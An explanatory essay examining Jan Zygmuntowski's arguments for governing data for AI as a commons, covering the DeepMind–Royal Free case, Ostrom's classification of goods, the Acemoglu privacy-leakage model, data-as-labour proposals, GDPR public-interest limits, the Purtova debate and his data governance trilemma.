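# Jan Zygmuntowski on data commons and democratic control of data for AI

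## Who Zygmuntowski is and what the dispute over data is about

Jan Zygmuntowski is a Polish economist who argues that communities should govern data together, as a commons, and that treating it as private property to own and trade is a mistake. He works on data governance, meaning the rules and power relations that decide who collects, accesses and uses data, and who gains from it. The question has become pressing largely because of AI. AI systems learn from recorded examples, often in enormous numbers, so whoever controls the records has considerable influence over who can build such systems and what they are for.

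Zygmuntowski studied at the Warsaw School of Economics, worked at the Polish Development Fund, and co-founded Instrat, a progressive think tank that he chaired from 2015 to 2020. In 2022 he was Data Commons Fellow at Open Future, a European think tank concerned with shared data, knowledge and culture. According to Open Future (2022), his research examined how to design institutions that manage data as a commons and provide public value. He now also uses the surname Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski. According to Sektor 3.0's profile *dr Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski*, he has a doctorate in management and quality sciences, lectures at Kozminski University in Warsaw, and is chief executive of PLZ, the cooperative that runs CoopTech Hub, a Polish centre for technology cooperatives. His speaker page for the 2026 European Economic Congress, *Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski*, lists him as the hub's programme director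 and co-chair of the Polish Economics Network.

He is a practitioner and a campaigner as well as an academic. According to CECOP's *The next generation of cooperativists in Poland*, the hub and PLZ both began in the summer of 2020, after local social entrepreneurs invited Zygmuntowski to join them. The founders reasoned that a cooperative should run an organisation that promotes cooperatives. The hub trains people who want to start a cooperative or convert a business into one, and it advises smaller towns. His fellowship at Open Future also included advocacy on the European Union's data strategy. In a recent TVP.Info interview, *Polska przejmie Carrefoura*, he gave qualified support to a state purchase of the Carrefour chain in Poland but warned that farmers have no great future there until they organise in cooperatives. His work on data also combines state intervention with organisation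 by users.

An article of 2018, which appears on Kozminski University's page *MA Jan Zygmuntowski*, already put forward platform cooperatives (online platforms that their workers or users own) as a counterweight to what he called cognitive capitalism. The argument about data itself developed over five texts, most of them joint work:

- *Kapitalizm sieci* ("Network capitalism"), a book of 2020, supplies the political economy. Zygmuntowski and his later co-authors cite it when they write that people's daily labour produces the wealth in data and that technology companies appropriate it.
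- Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, add the economic claim that data have the properties of a commons, and propose public institutions to look after them. Laura Zoboli is a specialist in European economic law at the University of Warsaw, and Paul Nemitz worked in the European Commission's justice department.
- Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022), in *Data Commons Primer*, turn the theory into nine design principles for policymakers. Alek Tarkowski is a sociologist and Open Future's strategy director.
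- Musidłowska, Wawrzyniak and Zygmuntowski (2022), in *Uwolnić potencjał danych* ("Unlocking the potential of data"), bring the idea to the Polish state. They wrote this August report for the digital affairs office of the Prime Minister's Chancellery, and it includes pilots for health data and for industrial and farm data.
- Zygmuntowski (2023), in *Data Governance in a Trilemma*, writing alone, models the conflict between protecting fundamental rights, generating economic value and serving the public interest, and reports on workshops about what building a data commons would take.

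The Polish report is easy to confuse with another that has the same main title. Wawrzyniak and Musidłowska published theirs, *Uwolnić potencjał danych*, through Instrat in May 2022 and credited Zygmuntowski only with expert support.

### Too much sharing and too little

The 2021 article opens with the case of the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service, which passed details of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind Health, the medical arm of an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Zygmuntowski and colleagues object on two grounds. First, they argue that the parties did too little to protect the data or to be clear about their use. In their view, this violated what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the principle that information people give in one setting, here a hospital, should travel only in ways that fit the expectations of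 that setting. They leave open whether it also broke the law. Their second objection is economic. A public health service had produced the records while treating people, and much of their value then went to a private company.

A million and a half patient records are worth a great deal to someone developing a medical AI system, but a single patient's record is worth very little because a machine cannot learn a pattern from one case. No patient alone could have bargained over that value or stopped the transfer by refusing to take part, since the set would have been just as useful without their record. The decision lay with the organisations that held the whole collection.

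The case is limited as evidence about AI. Zygmuntowski and colleagues document access to the Royal Free records on poor terms, but they do not trace any AI product to those records or show that the access led to profit. They also suggest that Google bought DeepMind partly to get NHS data, but they admit that this is speculation and cite only a book that Nemitz co-wrote.

Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski returned to the same records a year later, when Google was facing a suit in Britain over DeepMind's use of them. As in a class action, one claimant was suing on behalf of everyone affected, and they cited the suit as an example of people getting better terms as a group than they could individually. By 2023, the growth of generative AI had led to a newer dispute that Zygmuntowski also discusses, the class action by artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt over image generators. He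 reads it as a fight between those who produce data and those who extract them, over copyright, compensation and ultimately who makes the decisions. This case is more relevant to data for AI than the hospital case because the artists are directly disputing the use of their work in AI products.

Zygmuntowski takes the opposite complaint just as seriously. Plenty of useful data stay in silos, closed stores inside the organisations that collected them, and never reach people who could use them well. Public bodies often cannot get the data they need to run services, and he gives the COVID-19 pandemic as the clearest example. Companies also lose out, because scattered, closed databases yield less than a well-run shared system would.

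Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company that shares a database containing personal information must meet all the usual obligations to the people in it. Zygmuntowski and colleagues accept that this discourages firms from sharing, but they point out that a firm can also use data protection as an excuse to keep rivals away from data that give it an advantage. They think the excuse has become less convincing because companies now have automated tools that separate personal from non-personal data precisely. They cite no source for this claim about the tools, which is probably truer of large technology firms than of a regional hospital.

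The complaints are that too much data went to DeepMind and that too little goes to everyone else. Both can be true if the problem is who decides, and on what terms, more than how much data is shared. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski say roughly this when they ask policymakers to worry less about the extent of sharing and more about its conditions. The two problems may even reinforce each other. People who have seen their data misused grow wary of all sharing, including the kind that would help them, so data stays in silos.

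### Private goods, public goods and common-pool resources

To argue who should decide, Zygmuntowski draws on the economics of shared resources, especially the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage fisheries, forests, pastures and groundwater. His argument relies mainly on two properties of a resource. Excludability is how easily someone can keep others from using it. Subtractability, also called rivalry, is how much one party's use reduces what is left for others.

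A loaf of bread scores high on both. The baker can refuse to hand it over until you pay, and once you have eaten it nobody else can. That makes it a private good. Street lighting scores low on both: the council cannot light the pavement for some passers-by and leave it dark for the rest, and your seeing by the lamp takes nothing from your neighbour. It is a public good. A fishery is the troublesome mixture. Keeping boats off open water is hard, yet every fish that one crew lands is a fish the others cannot catch. Ostrom's name for a resource of this type, with low excludability and high subtractability, is a common-pool resource. (The remaining combination, easy to fence off but not used up, covers things like a subscription television channel. Economists call these club goods or toll goods.)

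The labels matter because each kind of good needs a different remedy. Markets handle bread tolerably well. Taxes usually pay for street lights, since few people would pay voluntarily for a light they can use anyway. If everyone can catch as many fish as they like, a fishery may run out. Ostrom studied communities that avoided this by making their own rules about who may take how much, checking that people followed them, and punishing those who didn't.

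A common-pool resource is different from a commons, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether or not anyone looks after it, and it becomes a commons when a community governs it. Similarly, a data commons, as Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski define it, includes the data, the community that governs them, and the institutions the community uses to govern them.

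Zygmuntowski and his co-authors class data with the fisheries, and a good part of their case depends on whether that classification is justified. At first sight data look like street lighting, since a copy costs next to nothing and the original stays where it was. A database behind a company's access controls looks more like the subscription channel.

### Four ways to govern data, and one the table omits

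Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz compare the options in a two-by-two table, based on who controls the data and who gains from them. They made the table by simplifying a classification that Micheli and colleagues published in 2020.

| | Individuals control the data, through legal rights | Institutions control the data, through trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Private parties gain** | Personal data sovereignty | Data collaboratives |
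| **The public gains** | Data cooperatives | Public data commons |

Under personal data sovereignty, each patient would own their hospital record, or hold something close to ownership, and decide alone whether to sell it. "Sovereignty" here means the autonomy of the individual, an idea the authors trace to the libertarian internet culture of the 1990s. In the 2023 article, however, Zygmuntowski uses "data sovereignty" to mean control by society, which is nearly the opposite. His whole argument starts from the objections to individual ownership of data.

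In a data collaborative, organisations agree among themselves to exchange data. The 2021 article uses the term mainly for business partnerships, while the primer uses it for voluntary agreements between public and private bodies. By the primer's description, the Royal Free's arrangement with DeepMind was, or at least closely resembled, a data collaborative, because two institutions settled the terms and a private company stood to gain.

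A data cooperative is an organisation run by its members, who pool their data for shared benefit. For example, patients with a rare disease might pool their records and vote on which researchers may see them. In a public data commons, a public body would instead set up a trusted space for sharing data in the public interest and act as its custodian. The body could hold data from companies as well as citizens, and it would set the conditions on which hospitals, universities and firms could use the data. The three authors favour this model.

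The table is perhaps too neat, since cooperatives fit poorly in their box. The authors put them under individual control, presumably because each person uses their own rights in deciding to join. But once members have pooled their data, they govern it by vote through an organisation, which is hard to distinguish from institutional control. It is also not obvious that the public benefits. The article's definition refers to mutual benefit, which means benefit to the members, and a patients' cooperative that sold a drug company access to its data and divided the money would belong in the top row. The authors accept that people may be able to combine the models to some extent, since different parties can use the same data repeatedly. The table is safest read as a description of who decides and who profits, rather than as an argument for any one model.

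Data trusts have no separate category in Zygmuntowski and colleagues' classification. A data trust is a third party that manages data under a legal duty to act in the beneficiaries' interest, much as a trustee looks after money for a child. The original classification did use the word "trust". The Living Library's abstract of *Emerging models of data governance in the age of datafication* lists the four models as data sharing pools, data cooperatives, public data trusts and personal data sovereignty. Zygmuntowski and colleagues changed "data sharing pools" to "data collaboratives" to match common usage. They changed "public data trusts" to "public data commons" because they believe data are commons by their properties. In choosing that name, they assume a conclusion they have not yet argued for at that point in the article.

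They concede that public data commons resemble the data trusts others have proposed, but say theirs would have a much wider scope because public administration would be in charge. Trusts may also be less democratic than cooperatives, because a cooperative's members take part in running it, while trustees owe loyalty to beneficiaries who may have no vote. A trust could sit in either row of the table, depending on whom its founders name as beneficiaries, such as the customers of one company or the population of a city. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski nonetheless count data trusts as a form of data commons.

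## The case against treating data as property or a tradable asset

Of the four models, personal data sovereignty has the most obvious appeal, because people would own their data and could charge the companies that now take it for nothing. Zygmuntowski and his co-authors give four reasons against it in the 2021 article and the 2022 primer. They say that data are not really commodities, that people who sell their own data expose others, that payment leaves the same companies in charge, and that individual rights neither protect groups nor serve the public. The authors tend to run these claims together, but they need separate treatment because some are much stronger than others, and some support milder remedies than the authors want.

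### Data as a fictitious commodity

The term "fictitious commodity" comes from Karl Polanyi, an economic historian whose book *The Great Transformation* (1944) describes how market society arose in nineteenth-century Britain. Polanyi defined a commodity as something people produce in order to sell it, such as bread. Labour does not fit this definition because it is human activity, and people do not live in order to supply it to employers. Land does not fit because it is a piece of nature that nobody produced. Money was his third example. Market economies trade all three as if someone had made them for sale. Polanyi thought this pretence was dangerous because a mill can store unsold cloth, but people who cannot sell their labour have no wages.

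Zygmuntowski and colleagues extend the idea to data. Data are recordings of something else, such as a person's habits, a worker's shift or the temperature of a river. Even readings from a factory machine depend on the people who operate it, and on whoever feeds and cares for those people. Once a company can price and sell a recording separately, it can profit while ignoring everything the recording came from. TNI's *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud*, a critique from a campaigning research institute, applies Polanyi in the same way. People talk to friends and family for the sake of talking, yet companies extract the traces of those conversations, combine them and sell them.

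This description fits search histories and hospital records. It fits less well when people produce data for sale, as with market research surveys or the examples that AI developers pay contractors to write. Under Polanyi's definition, such data is an ordinary commodity, though the contractors' labour is still a fictitious one.

Where the description does fit, it still does not show that selling data harms anyone. People sell driftwood and old love letters, which nobody made for sale, without obvious harm. Polanyi's case against the labour market rested on what it did to workers, and the case against data markets needs similar evidence of harm to people. Workers have to be present when their labour is used, whereas a person's data can be copied and used without them. The harm comes later, if somebody uses the copy to refuse them a loan or raise their insurance premium. That is a reason to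 control how companies use data. A ban on selling data would not do this, because companies could still use the data they collect themselves.

Zygmuntowski and colleagues suggest one harm that comes from the act of selling data. People who can sell everything about themselves may start to treat their own lives as goods, and to charge for what they once did as favours. They also warn that every online purchase could involve a second sale, of the data about the purchase, with its own small print. Both predictions are plausible, but Zygmuntowski and colleagues offer no measurements to support them. And people still buy and sell labour, under laws on hours, safety and minimum pay. If data resemble labour, the natural conclusion is to regulate the trade in data, as some of Zygmuntowski's rivals propose.

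### When one person's sale exposes another

A mathematical model in *Too Much Data*, by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), supports the second claim. (Zygmuntowski's texts cite the 2019 working paper.) In the model, a platform earns more the better it can predict its users, who each own their data and can sell them or refuse. But users resemble one another, so data from one improve the platform's predictions about the rest. Some information can therefore leak about people who have sold nothing. The economists define the information leaked about a person as the amount by which the shared data reduce the average squared error of the platform's predictions about that person.

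Suppose a user values each unit of privacy at *v*. If they sell their data, an amount *L*₁ leaks about them. If they refuse, *L*₀ still leaks through other people. The lowest price they will accept is *v* × (*L*₁ − *L*₀), because refusing protects only the information that would not leak anyway. As more people sell, *L*₀ rises and this price falls.

Selling personal data can harm people who aren't part of the sale, as an invented example shows. Anna will sell her data for 1, while Bartek, who has a lot in common with her, would want 10 for his. A buyer values full information about each of them at 4, and Anna's data reveal 80% of the information about Bartek. The buyer therefore gains 4 from learning about Anna and 3.2 from learning about Bartek, or 7.2 in total. Anna loses privacy worth 1 to her, which the buyer pays for. Bartek loses privacy worth 8 to him and is paid nothing. The sale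 destroys privacy worth 9 for a gain of 7.2, but Anna and the buyer have no reason to call it off.

Anna's sale also weakens Bartek's bargaining position. Since only a fifth of his information is still private, he would now accept 2 for his data, when he would have wanted 10 before her sale. Anyone who saw him ask for 2 might wrongly conclude that he cares little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues see the same problem in real markets, where economists often take people's willingness to give data away as proof that they do not mind. In their model, a platform facing two users with equal concern for privacy can pay less for both people's data than for one person's if the correlation between them is above about 0.85, because each sale lowers the price the other seller will accept.

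This is the best argument against individual ownership in either of Zygmuntowski's texts, and it does not rely on Polanyi. The users in the model already own their data, and the market still fails because Anna's property right allows her to sell information about Bartek.

The right response is less clear. The table compares the options in the example but leaves out payments and taxes, which only move money from one party to another.

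| | Buyer's gain | Anna's privacy loss | Bartek's privacy loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna sells freely | 7.2 | 1 | 8 | −1.8 |
| The state bans the sale, or taxes it at 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A mediator removes what Anna's data reveal about Bartek | 4 | 1 | 0 | +3 |

A ban is better than the open market here only because Bartek values his privacy so highly. If he had valued it at 2 instead of 10, his loss would have been 1.6 and the sale would have produced a surplus of 4.6, which a ban would have prevented. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the market is efficient when nobody values their privacy more than the platform values the information, although the platform may still take most of the gain. Closing the market helps when enough people feel like Bartek and enough others resemble them. In one of the paper's examples, with two groups of ten users, quite weak correlations between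 the groups are enough for a ban to help. The paper leaves the empirical question of how many people feel as Bartek does to later research.

The tax in the table equals the harm to Bartek, so it stops Anna's sale but does not affect sellers whose data reveal nothing about anyone else. Taxes tailored to each person could in theory produce the ideal outcome, but the authority would have to know what everyone's data reveal and how much everyone minds the disclosure. A flat rate is easier to run, but it may also stop harmless sales.

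The economists themselves propose a mediator that collects data from both Anna and Bartek, uses Bartek's data to remove whatever Anna's would reveal about him, and passes on the rest. In the model, this always does at least as well as either the open market or a ban. But the mediator has to see Bartek's data to protect him, and the economists assume that everyone can trust it.

Zygmuntowski and colleagues cite the paper to support the view that only a mediator would improve matters. This overstates its findings, since taxes or a ban can help too. More importantly, the mediator in the model is a kind of broker. Anna still sells her data for the same price of 1, and the broker need not be public or democratic. The paper supports putting an institution between people and buyers, but not taking data off the market. A public custodian might be the easiest mediator to trust, but Zygmuntowski would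 have to show that separately.

The primer strays further from its source when Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski cite the working paper for the claim that private ownership of data, combined with network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it), will lead to a "winner takes all" outcome. The published version does not derive this result. It models two competing platforms and finds that competition need not cure the excess of sharing and may make things worse. One reason is that users who want to limit what others reveal about them may split between the platforms, even though everyone would get a better service on one. That is almost the opposite of "winner takes all". The paper therefore does not provide grounds for expecting a few companies to dominate data markets, though there may well be good grounds elsewhere.

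The model also fits targeted advertising, where a company profits by predicting particular people, better than it fits medical AI, where patterns in Anna's record might help doctors treat Bartek. It counts social benefits as part of what the platform gains, so it leaves out any benefit the platform cannot charge for. If such benefits are large, the market may produce too little data sharing, which is the view of many of the economists whom Acemoglu and colleagues are answering.

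### Paying people for their data

The third claim is aimed at people who want to keep the market but make it fair. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) objects that technology companies treat user data as capital that the companies create by watching people. It argues that users help create the data and should share in the proceeds. Its authors include Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had proposed payment for data in a 2013 book, and the economist Glen Weyl.

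*Should we treat data as labor?*, a companion commentary by Lanier and Weyl, explains that a person who tags a friend in a photograph or tells a voice assistant to skip a song is helping to train an algorithm. A few large companies buy nearly all such data, so they can hold the price down, much as the only employer in a town can hold down wages, which economists call monopsony. Payment would give people a reason to supply better data, which would make AI more productive, and would give them some income if AI displaces their jobs.

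Both this theory and the leakage model imply that data are too cheap, but a monopsonist buys less data than a competitive market would, whereas the platform in *Too Much Data* often gets too much. Higher prices would encourage people to supply more data, which is good on Lanier and Weyl's account but could leave Bartek worse off.

Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski reply that selling personal data would give people a share of the value produced from it, but Big Tech would still control how that value is produced. They think it is more useful to ask who makes the rules on access than who owns the data. This is a good objection to payment alone, because a user who receives a few euros a year has no more say than before over what a company builds.

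But Lanier and Weyl accept that users are weak individually, and besides ownership rights and perhaps a "minimum data wage", they want data labour unions that could call strikes and vouch for the quality of members' data. Zygmuntowski and colleagues dismiss such unions on the grounds that they would share the proceeds more fairly but leave commodification unquestioned. A year later, the primer listed data unions among the forms a data commons can take and praised collective bargaining by trade unions. The primer's view is more convincing, because a union can bargain over how a company uses data as well as what it pays.

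Existing unions have already negotiated limits on how employers use AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, under which studios may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and may not require writers to use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. These terms give workers more than a share of the money. However, writers and actors have employers who need them to turn up to work. A person who leaves a social network takes almost nothing away from it, and the company may keep their old posts and the models it has trained on them. A data strike would therefore need an enforceable right to have data deleted, and probably limits on the use of models already trained on it.

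Recent defenders of treating data as labour make fairly modest claims. Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?*, accepts that scrolling and clicking are not work in the usual sense, but argues that users' bargaining position is enough like that of workers to justify similar regulation. Kim and Vincent, in *Rethinking Data as Labor*, call such activity a thin form of labour and think fair terms matter more than ownership. They expect data unions and strikes to give users only modest bargaining power. The founders of an early Dutch data union were more hopeful. According to Netkwesties' *Collective representation with first data labor union*, they wanted millions of members but thought Facebook and Google would invite them to negotiate well before they had that many. Even if invited, though, a union would have little bargaining power if it had nothing to withhold.

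Competition law may also obstruct collective bargaining over data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that online communities, unions, non-profits and firms bargain together over the information that AI developers use. A competition regulator may see a large group of sellers who agree on terms as a cartel, so the paper recommends that American regulators state that such bargaining is lawful. It also recommends that AI safety advocates fund the effort, on the grounds that AI will otherwise concentrate power dangerously.

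A union might even solve the problem of Anna and Bartek, but only if both joined. It would then want at least 9 for Anna's data, to cover both members' losses. The buyer would pay no more than 7.2, so there would be no sale, even without a ban. If Bartek stayed out, the union would have no reason to count his loss of 8, and Anna's data would expose him as before. A union also represents its members, not the public, so it might hold out for a high price from a cancer researcher as readily as from an advertiser.

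### Consent, group harms and the public interest

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, offers another way to strengthen individuals that does not depend on selling data. It gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases delete their data, and companies often rely on their consent to use it. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski call the law a major victory for privacy advocates, but they object that it makes each person responsible for a problem nobody can manage alone.

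Cookie banners are their main example. Few people read them, and many banners make refusing so slow and confusing that people accept everything. They also cite data portability, the right to move one's data between services. They say most observers consider it a failure because it relied on individuals deciding to move.

Better banners would help with the first problem, but some harms do not depend on whether anyone understood what they agreed to. Suppose an insurer learns from a few hundred willing customers that people on a certain housing estate are often ill, and raises premiums for the whole estate. Each customer may have given good consent. But their neighbours face Bartek's problem on a larger scale, since they never saw a consent form and might not know that the insurer had made any prediction about them.

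Still, weak enforcement may account for some of the failure that Zygmuntowski and colleagues attribute to individual rights. They themselves call poor enforcement the data economy's biggest weakness, and complain that regulators had no rule of investigating the largest collectors first. Competition law can also help. In 2019 Germany's competition authority found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making people grant broad permission to collect their data before they could use the service. Such action can make consent freer, though it would not give the neighbours a say.

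The authors also object that the usual debate between privacy and profit leaves out the public's interest in using data, including data that companies keep in silos. Individual ownership could make this problem worse. A city that had to buy location data from each resident to plan its bus routes would get data mostly from people who needed the money, and might put the routes in the wrong places.

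Zygmuntowski and colleagues argue that European law already allows important public interests to take priority over data protection. As they described the law in 2021, the rights to privacy and data protection are not absolute, and courts weigh them against other rights and interests. But a government cannot simply invoke the public good. The authors give three conditions:

- **A basis in law.** The EU or a member state must legislate for a specific public purpose and set out how the GDPR's rules apply to it.
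- **Necessity.** The measure must be necessary in a democratic society, so it should fail if a less intrusive one would do the job.
- **Proportionality.** The intrusion must not be out of proportion to the purpose.

A law that let a health agency use hospital records to track an epidemic, for a limited time and under strict security, would have a good chance of meeting all three. Opening the same records by law to anyone who wanted to "improve AI" would not state a specific purpose.

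Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how privacy is weighed against other interests. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man wanted Google to stop listing old information about him in its search results. The court ruled that his privacy outweighed Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information, because neither he nor the information was of public importance. In *Manni* (2017), a businessman wanted an official company register to erase the record of his former company's bankruptcy, and the court decided that the public's interest in access came first. These cases support the claim that other interests can outweigh privacy. However, both concern access to published information about one person, so they do not show that a large data commons, which would let many organisations reuse the medical records of millions of people, would pass the same test.

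The authors add that the court does not generally let a company's economic interest outweigh a person's interest in data protection. An AI developer could not rely on commercial benefit alone and would need a public purpose that a legislature had approved. Member states also define the public interest differently, which may lead companies to keep their processing within one country. The authors see this as an obstacle to a common European approach, although they accept that some variation is reasonable.

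This claim is in some tension with the one about leakage. Anna's record reveals as much about Bartek to a public agency as to an advertiser, and he may object just as strongly. Under private ownership Anna makes the decision that exposes him, whereas a public interest law gives that decision to a legislature, which can go ahead, subject to the courts, even if both of them refuse.

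## Whether data are a commons, and who should choose between competing goals

Someone still has to decide what happens to the information that Anna's record reveals about Bartek. Zygmuntowski wants the community that the data concern to decide, and he has given two different arguments for this. His economic argument is that data are by nature a resource people have to manage together. His political argument is that data serve conflicting goals, so the people who live with the outcome should decide how to balance them. The political argument is better, and he has come to rely on it more.

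### Overusing something that nobody uses up

In 2021, Zygmuntowski and colleagues argued that data have become a common-pool resource, though they accepted that data look like a public good because copying does not use them up.

Zygmuntowski and colleagues start from a remark by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess that technology can change what kind of good something is. Once people can capture something they couldn't before, as intellectual property rights let them do with knowledge, it may need management and protection. Zygmuntowski and colleagues think surveillance technology has made data possible to capture in the same way. They widen the meaning of subtractability to cover any case where overconsumption endangers the system that sustains the resource, even if no single unit disappears.

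Zygmuntowski and colleagues argue that misuse of data harms people's rights and then makes them trust digital systems less. Heavy use by dominant firms skews the distribution of gains, such as profits from innovation, and helps those firms capture markets. If nobody controls these uses, companies restrict access to data again, individuals lose power against them, and the data ecosystem becomes less sustainable. They conclude that data are by nature a common-pool resource, regardless of how anyone manages them.

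They were arguing with Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar at Utrecht University. In *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, Purtova (2021) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call data a commons, either that data are a common-pool resource or that people should hold data in common whatever properties data have. She rejects the first claim, because one person's use of data does not make the data deteriorate or run out. Ostrom derived her design principles from common-pool resources, so Purtova objects when people who only mean that data *should* be common borrow those principles. She allows that some of them may still apply, since they also deal with general problems of cooperation.

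Zygmuntowski and colleagues reply that this ignores the far-reaching consequences of using data unsustainably. But the reply does not show that data deteriorate. Purtova and van Maanen point out in *Thinking of data as an economic good* (2022) that the harm in this account is to privacy, trust or some other interest of the people concerned, and they therefore call the argument internally inconsistent. The 2021 article also mentions threats to data themselves, such as poor quality and data that nobody can find, but Purtova and van Maanen see no convincing evidence that heavy use causes them. If data are hard to find because a few large companies hold them, those companies have succeeded in keeping others out, which makes data a club good.

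Excludability is a separate problem for the argument. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski say that it is hard to exclude people from data because gatekeeping takes large legal and technical investments, and because society loses the innovation that wider use would bring. Lost innovation is a good reason to object to restricting access, but it does not make restricting access difficult. Data sit on physical machines, and the owner of those machines can refuse access. Purtova and van Maanen note that Facebook generally lets outsiders have its users' data only through a controlled interface. Zygmuntowski himself complains about data silos, which can exist only if data holders are able to exclude others.

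### What survives of the economic argument

The claim about gains is the easiest to reject. If two commodity traders read the same weather forecast, each may earn less than if they alone had read it, but neither has used up any of the forecast. If competition for profit made a resource subtractable, nearly all useful knowledge would be subtractable. Zygmuntowski and colleagues partly concede this when they write that consuming data is not rival in itself but contributes to rivalry in a capitalist economy.

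Trust is much more like a fishery than data are, because one user can use it up and leave less for others. Purtova and van Maanen trace a version of this idea to Priscilla Regan, who argued in 2002 that personal information degrades as people come to resent the trade in it, because the records become incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. Suppose patients learn that their hospital passed records to an advertiser. Some stop telling their doctor about their drinking or their depression, and a cancer researcher who asks for the records the following year gets worse ones. It is also hard to stop a careless organisation from depleting the trust that a whole health service depends on.

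Something similar may be happening with AI training material. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI collectively, refers to a shrinking supply of openly licensed data. If publishers withdraw their work because AI developers took it on terms they dislike, one developer's use reduces what the next can get, although existing copies are unaffected.

Even so, the comparison with fishing is imperfect. Even the most careful crew reduces the stock of fish, but a careful researcher doesn't reduce patients' trust and may increase it. Misuse of data is closer to pollution than to overfishing, so the remedy is rules about conduct rather than a quota on users.

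The reinterpretation therefore changes the concept by moving the scarcity from data to the social system around them, where Purtova had already put it in 2017. She described an ecosystem of people, platforms and data, in which data are a yield, like fish from a fishery, and people are part of the stock that produces it. She also read subtractability broadly enough to include damage to society's values. Zygmuntowski and colleagues cite that work for the harms they describe, so the two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Purtova and van Maanen's solution is to treat data as a club good and also as part of some larger common-pool resource, such as scientific knowledge or privacy. Similarly, a fish on a market stall is a private good that came from a common-pool resource.

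Zygmuntowski has not kept to the 2021 position. In August 2022 he and Tarkowski wrote in the primer that data had turned out to be subtractable. The report for the Polish government came out the same month. Its English version, Wawrzyniak, Musidłowska and Zygmuntowski (2022), *Unleashing the potential of data*, describes data as "not competitive in consumption" because repeated use cannot exhaust them, and cites Zygmuntowski's 2020 work. The two statements are compatible only if "subtractable" has its new meaning in the primer and the Polish report relies on the ordinary meaning.

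The Polish report still recommends managing data as a common resource, but its reason is that data are infrastructure. Like a road or a power grid, a database can serve many purposes, and more people can benefit if more people can use it. The primer makes this argument too, drawing on the legal scholar Brett Frischmann.

The infrastructure argument is the stronger economic case because it is consistent with data being almost free to copy. But it supports wide access on fair terms, which a regulator could also require of a private company, as many countries do with electricity networks. It gives no particular reason for users to govern the database themselves.

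Ostrom's principles may be useful even if data are not a common-pool resource. Zygmuntowski and colleagues cite Fisher and Fortmann's 2010 study of data sharing among scientists, in which the successful cases largely followed such principles. Where sharing led to conflict, the rules on who could take what were unclear, and people had little influence over them. This is some evidence for the possibility that Purtova left open. But research groups are small and their members often know one another, so a national store of health records would be a much harder test of the principles.

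### "Are commons" and "should be commons"

The primer names the two claims that Purtova separated, using a distinction from the legal scholar Tommaso Fia. Structuralists hold that data *are* commons because their properties call for collective management, while functionalists hold that data *should be* commons and propose collective rights in data to correct injustice and strengthen the communities the data describe. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski say the two approaches complement each other, like the wave and particle descriptions in quantum physics.

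The comparison with physics is too generous. Physicists need both descriptions because both fit the experiments. Structuralism makes a factual claim about data, and if that claim is false, combining it with a moral claim does not make it true.

Zygmuntowski's moral claim does not depend on how economists classify data. A hospital bed is a private good by their definition, since staff can turn a patient away and two patients cannot use the bed at once. Many countries still provide hospital care collectively, on the grounds that rationing it by wealth is unjust. A society can likewise hold data in common for reasons of justice, whether or not anyone can deplete them.

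Without structuralism, functionalists can no longer say that the nature of data settles the matter, so they need a moral reason. Purtova asks what that reason could be for *all* data, and thinks it is easier to find for personal data, which affect people beyond the individual they describe. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski give much the same reason when they call data relational, meaning that data record relations between people and depend on the people who help produce them. They argue that the more relational the data, the stronger the community's claim. This is persuasive for Anna's medical record, but much less so for temperature readings from a river.

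According to the primer, the infrastructure argument applies particularly to non-personal data. This argument is weak for that kind of data, so the two complement each other to some extent, but they mostly cover different kinds of data.

The moral argument can also justify closing data off. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Opening a collection of texts to every AI developer can violate the authority of the people it came from. It would be hard to explain why this is wrong if data were simply infrastructure.

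In 2021 Zygmuntowski and his co-authors denied that collective management was what made data a commons. By 2023 his definition had shifted towards the functionalist side. In that year's article, data commons are models in which data are governed collectively as a shared resource. A cooperative qualifies, but a data trust qualifies only if its rules provide for collective governance.

The newer definition is easier to defend, but it may be too broad. Purtova and van Maanen make the same criticism of a school of legal scholars who treat any collectively governed resource as a commons. A database of drivers' movements run jointly by several carmakers might count as a commons under such a definition. To exclude it, Zygmuntowski needs to say which goals a commons should serve, and he tries to do so with the trilemma.

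### The data governance trilemma

Zygmuntowski draws the trilemma as a triangle, with a goal at each corner: protecting fundamental rights, generating economic value and serving the public interest. He associates rights with civil society, economic value with the market, and the public interest with the state, but accepts that real organisations mix their aims. Each edge represents an approach that serves the goals at its two ends and works against the goal at the opposite corner.

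| Edge | What it means | Goals it serves | Goal it works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data sovereignty** | Society controls data, with democratic legitimacy | Fundamental rights and the public interest | Economic value |
| **Data ownership** | Individuals control their own data and may profit from them | Fundamental rights and economic value | The public interest |
| **Data extractivism** | Firms and governments together take data and give little back | Economic value and the public interest | Fundamental rights |

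Real arrangements lie somewhere inside the triangle. Zygmuntowski thinks the present one favours economic value, and that the growing demand for data rights and sovereignty is a reaction to this.

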